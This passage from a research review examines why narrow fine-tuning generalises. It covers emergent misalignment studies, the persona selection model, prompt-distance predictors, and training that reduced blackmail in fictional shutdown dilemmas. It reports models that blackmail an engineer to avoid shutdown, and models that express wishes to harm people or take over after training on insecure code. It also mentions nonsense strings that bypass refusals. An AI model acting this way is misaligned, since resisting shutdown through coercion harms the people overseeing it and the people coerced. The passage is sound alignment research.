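The test format also made the task harder for small models. For multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the scores for the first token, so the models had to work out the usual answer and reverse it before producing any text. Some failures could therefore have occurred because the models couldn't do that computation. All five models had been through a developer's full post-training, so the study doesn't show how a base model tuned on a thousand examples would do. It does show that old habits can persist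 after much more training than that.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Models fine-tuned only on poems gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so narrow data can teach a model to answer questions in general. It can also teach general behaviour that nobody intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on code with security vulnerabilities, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated prompts, even expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

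According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. The second of these controls matters more because the code still contained vulnerabilities and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, recommendations of extreme sports and even unpopular tastes in art and music. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter. The size of the effect is less certain. Betley and colleagues' original test had only eight questions, and later work found that the measured rate changes substantially depending on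 which AI judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

A rule such as "write insecure code, and otherwise behave as before" would fit the training data just as well as a broad change in behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong examples of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for activations from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned model, so some of the unevenness across questions was already present before post-training.

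### Does fine-tuning select a character?

One explanation is that the base model has learned to portray many kinds of people, and fine-tuning changes which of them it portrays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view, which it credits to earlier writers. To predict the text of a novel or a forum thread, a base model needs some representation of the characters' goals, beliefs and style. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks et al. predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt.

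The formula for competing rules also applies to competing characters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious programmer leaves a vulnerability in half of all answers and a conscientious one in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three of them turn prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against malice into even odds. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it and the odds don't change. That matches Betley and colleagues' educational control. It also matches inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts and the trained model does not become broadly misaligned.

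The account also fits some odder results. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to write that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the 19th century might have. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but not on any examples of it doing so. The model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

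Researchers also found an internal feature in misaligned versions of GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning. Adjusting it strengthened or suppressed the bad behaviour. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues concede that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence in their favour.

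Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the account is. Models make mistakes that no ordinary person would, such as outputting that 3 + 5 does not equal 8 and then, a line later, that it does. Nearly meaningless strings of text can also make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a network portraying its character badly. They may be right, but this explanation is difficult to refute because it could account for any unhuman behaviour.

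One of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the view, in which a fine-tuned model only predicts text under a revised guess about the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected the model's prediction of a coin flip, which the Assistant doesn't control.

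The LessWrong post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* objects that human learning differs greatly from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so after a huge amount of such training, a simulated character might not resemble a person with the same traits. This objection is weaker for a model tuned on a thousand demonstrations, because most of its behaviour still comes from pretraining.

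### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, use a prompt's distance from the training data to predict harmful answers, and reject the more complicated idea that the model takes on an evil character. They selected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and used the original model's internal activations to measure how far each lay from the average of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

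We would expect this if training spreads through shared features, but the correlation makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts and reported the network layer with the best result. Many other layers did show the same pattern.

They also rewrote datasets in a new format while keeping the content. For example, a medical question answered with bad advice became a request for a program, answered with code containing the same bad advice. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, and data written as advice produced more misalignment than data written as code.

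If every dataset selected the same malicious character, the changes inside the models should look alike. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions of change produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned. They also report that distance does not predict how harmful a model's answers are when it is prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to play an evil character.

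These results are evidence against a single shared "evil" direction, but they are consistent with a weaker version of the character account, in which different data select different bad characters. The two explanations also don't conflict on every point. Distance predicts where harmful answers will appear but doesn't explain why a model trained on bad medical advice gives harmful answers about other subjects instead of mistaken ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the cause contested and notes that researchers have used such different training setups that nobody can test the explanations against each other.

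### Training that stays narrow

Developers usually have the opposite problem. They want good behaviour to spread to new inputs, and it often doesn't. The few refusals in LIMA's training data did not teach the model to recognise implicit malice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with far more data.

Researchers wanted to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their test scenarios. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios (30 million tokens) in which the assistant never took the harmful action. The rate fell only to 15%.

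They then generated new responses with an extra instruction to think about ethics and transparency, and deleted the instruction before training. The actions were as harmless as before, but the responses now included reasons for them. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. Yet training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

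A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens, about four times as many as LIMA, matched the 85-million-token set on the dilemmas and gave the best overall score on the audits. It contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant took no actions and was under no threat itself. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and without that revision the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

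Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, before generic chat fine-tuning. With their best mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. Their explanation is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model relies on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

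Even so, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, co-authored the persona selection model, so this assessment comes from someone sympathetic to the idea that training can select a character.

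### Why some narrow training spreads

The advice conversations were much less like the test dilemmas than the 10,000 training scenarios were, yet the conversations helped more, so similarity between prompts can't be the whole explanation.

How unexpected the training responses are may also matter, because training a model on text it would have written anyway changes it little. Claude had written the responses in the first set of scenarios itself, and it already behaved well in 78% of the test cases, so those responses were probably quite likely before training. Insecure code is far less expected from an assistant trained to be helpful, and so is a long ethical explanation where the model would usually just do the task.

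The context of a response also affects how much it reveals about character. When Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training, misbehaviour fell by more than it did with the same responses alone. Refusing to blackmail someone is stronger evidence of good character when the instructions encourage blackmail. Inoculation prompting does the reverse by giving bad behaviour an innocent explanation, which makes it weaker evidence of bad character.

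This account fits the results, but it combines experiments that used different models and measures. The studies of emergent misalignment mostly scored answers to questions, while Kutasov and colleagues mostly scored actions in staged scenarios. They also changed several things at once, since the advice data differed from the scenarios in subject, length and the care taken over the answers. A direct test would train one copy of a model on expected responses and another on unexpected responses to the same prompts, then measure both copies on the same unrelated tasks.
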